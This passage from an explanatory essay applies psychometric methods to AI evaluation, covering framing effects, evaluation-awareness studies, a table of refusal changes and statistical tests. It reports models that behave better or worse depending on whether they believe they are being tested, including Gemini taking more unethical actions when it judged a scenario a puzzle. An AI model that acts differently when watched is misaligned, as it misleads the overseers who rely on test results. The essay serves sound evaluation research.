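Many people's blood pressure, by contrast, really does rise in a doctor's surgery, and the cuff correctly measures the higher pressure. Similarly, the model might really be more candid about its mistakes when the prompt mentions a test. In that case, the six rises could reflect a trait increase of 0.5 with no change in the intercepts, but an increase of 0.25 with intercept shifts of 5, 4 and 3 points would fit equally well. The developer can't use data on these six scenarios to distinguish between these explanations without an anchor item that the framing is known not to bias.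 *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* discusses the same ambiguity in ability tests.

The blood pressure example also shows that invariance doesn't make a test result representative. Even if the battery measures candour equally well under both framings, a score of 66 in a test would overstate how candid the model is at work, where it scores 58.

A model's weights determine how it responds to every context, so identical weights don't settle the question. A model might report mistakes only when it believes someone is checking, and its weights would fix that disposition. The developer could define candour as the model's average tendency to report mistakes across all contexts, which the framing can't change, or as its tendency in the present context, which the framing can change. The first definition seems better for comparing releases, and the second for predicting what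 a model will do in a particular deployment.

The right definition may also depend on the trait. Kocielnik and colleagues gave eleven models a questionnaire in one conversation, then checked whether their behaviour recurred in a second. Implicit bias recurred almost perfectly, honesty partly and sycophancy not at all. There is similar evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, researchers suppressed the model's internal signals connected with being tested. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but its deception and power-seeking hardly changed. A single battery covering all of these behaviours might need a different assumption for each.

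### Framing effects in real models

Researchers have measured framing effects mostly on refusals of harmful requests, which are easier to score than candour. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request followed one of five short notes. One said that the conversation was a scored safety test, another said only that an AI safety team reviewed the responses, and the baseline gave no such information.

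*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) was a smaller pilot with 20 requests, each framed as part of an evaluation, as a message from a real user, or neutrally.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Change in percentage points |
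|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Safety test, against no note | Refusal of harmful requests | +13.8 |
| Garg and colleagues | Safety test, against no note | Refusal of benign requests | +3.9 |
| Garg and colleagues | Review by a safety team, against no note | Refusal of harmful requests | +7.1 |
| Nayan and colleagues | "A grader will assess your response", against no framing | Compliance with harmful requests | −4.8 |
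| Nayan and colleagues | "This is a real situation", against no framing | Compliance with harmful requests | −5.8 |
| Burnat and Davidson, OLMo 3 Instruct | Evaluation, against neutral | Refusal | +11.8 |
| Burnat and Davidson, OLMo 3 base model | Evaluation, against real user | Refusal | −10.7 |

The average rise of 8 points in the constructed battery is therefore realistic, although candour might respond differently from refusal. In the study by Garg and colleagues, the safety-test note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. The rise was smallest where refusal rates were already high. In Telugu and Kannada, one model refused more than 91% of harmful requests even without the note. Such a ceiling can change loadings as well as averages, because respondents near the top of the scale can't differ much.

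The results also depend on what the researcher compares the test framing with. In Nayan and colleagues' study, the graded and "real" framings both lowered compliance, from 18.0% to 13.2% and 12.2% respectively. A researcher who compared only these two framings would have found a difference of one percentage point and might have concluded that framing hardly matters.

The wording of each framing also matters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared models' internal activity under evaluation and deployment prompts. The evaluation wording stayed the same, but a statistic based on the difference in activity rose from 0.170 in the smallest model to 0.217 in the largest with one deployment wording, and fell from 0.242 to 0.188 with another. A developer should therefore write several versions of each framing. Otherwise, a difference attributed to testing may be due to the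 wording of one sentence.

Training can reverse the direction of the effect. The base version of OLMo 3 refused less under the evaluation framing than with a supposed real user, whereas the instruction-tuned version refused slightly more, though not significantly so. Training raised refusals by 34 points under the evaluation framing and by 19 points with the real user. This suggests that a model's response to framing is partly learned, but the evidence comes from only 20 requests. A second AI judge, which asked whether a response contained unsafe material, also largely removed the differences Burnat and Davidson found between model families. Nayan and colleagues' results also depended on the scoring method. Of their 140 framing effects, 21 were significant when an AI judge scored the responses, but only one was significant when they searched for keywords.

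A model doesn't always behave better than in ordinary use when it recognises that a test is artificial. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* examined Gemini's written reasoning in three sets of ethical tests. Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it concluded that it was in a safety test, but more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. The researchers didn't control what Gemini believed, so this is only a correlation. Still, it means that one framing can have several effects. If a model takes some of the six scenarios for safety tests and others for puzzles, the word "test" could raise some scores and lower others, and a change in a single trait with positive loadings would not explain the result.

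### Comparing the scenarios one at a time

None of the three refusal studies estimated loadings. They directly compared the answers under each framing, which is often the most sensible approach with a single model because it needs no population of respondents.

In the constructed battery, suppose the model conceals the deleted file in 30% of calls framed as ordinary work, mentions it vaguely in 40% and reports it fully in 30%. In calls framed as a test, the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. The average scores are 50 and 60, as in the first table. With 1,000 calls under each framing, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 1.7.

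Comparing whole distributions can reveal changes that averages hide. Schwager and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a three-point scale with steps of 50,

$$W = 50\,\big(|F_1(0) - F_2(0)| + |F_1(50) - F_2(50)|\big)$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of answers with a score of at most $s$. For the two distributions above, $W$ is 50 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10, the same as the difference between the averages. If the test framing had instead produced 45% concealed, 10% vague and 45% full reports, the average would have stayed at 50 but $W$ would have been 15. The model would have become both more secretive and more open, which a safety team would certainly want to know.

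When each request gets a single yes-or-no result under each framing, researchers can use McNemar's test, as Garg and colleagues did. It uses only the requests whose results differ between framings and tests whether they changed mostly in one direction. For example, if 30 of 200 requests change from compliance to refusal and 6 change the other way, the statistic is (30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 16, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

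Testing each scenario separately also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to 26% for six independent tests at the 5% level, so the developer should correct for the number of tests. Averaging the scenarios avoids this correction but can hide an unusual scenario. In the pilot by Burnat and Davidson, a single request produced 29 of the 48 harmful responses from OLMo 3 Instruct.

Calling the model more times doesn't make six scenarios representative of all the mistakes it might make. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample of possible ones, the average rise of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval from 6.1 to 9.9, even when the developer knows each scenario's rise exactly. A single situation also mixes the trait with the details of that situation, which is part of the reason *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gave for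 leaving its scenario items out of its main factor analysis. For example, a model might report a deleted file because it is candid or because it has learned a rule about customer data.

A developer who compares scenarios one at a time can't convert the results into a change in candour. The score rose by 10 points on the deleted-file scenario and by 6 on the wrong-date scenario. With the persona loadings of 20 and 12, both rises correspond to the same 0.5 increase in candour, but with the wording loadings of 6 and 10, they correspond to very different increases. Garg and colleagues face the same problem with their rises of 13.8 points for harmful requests and 3.9 for benign ones. The note might have biased the two kinds of request differently, or it might have made the models more cautious in general, with responses to harmful requests depending more on caution. Without loadings, the developer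 also can't put the model on a common scale with other models or predict how much its score would rise on a seventh scenario.
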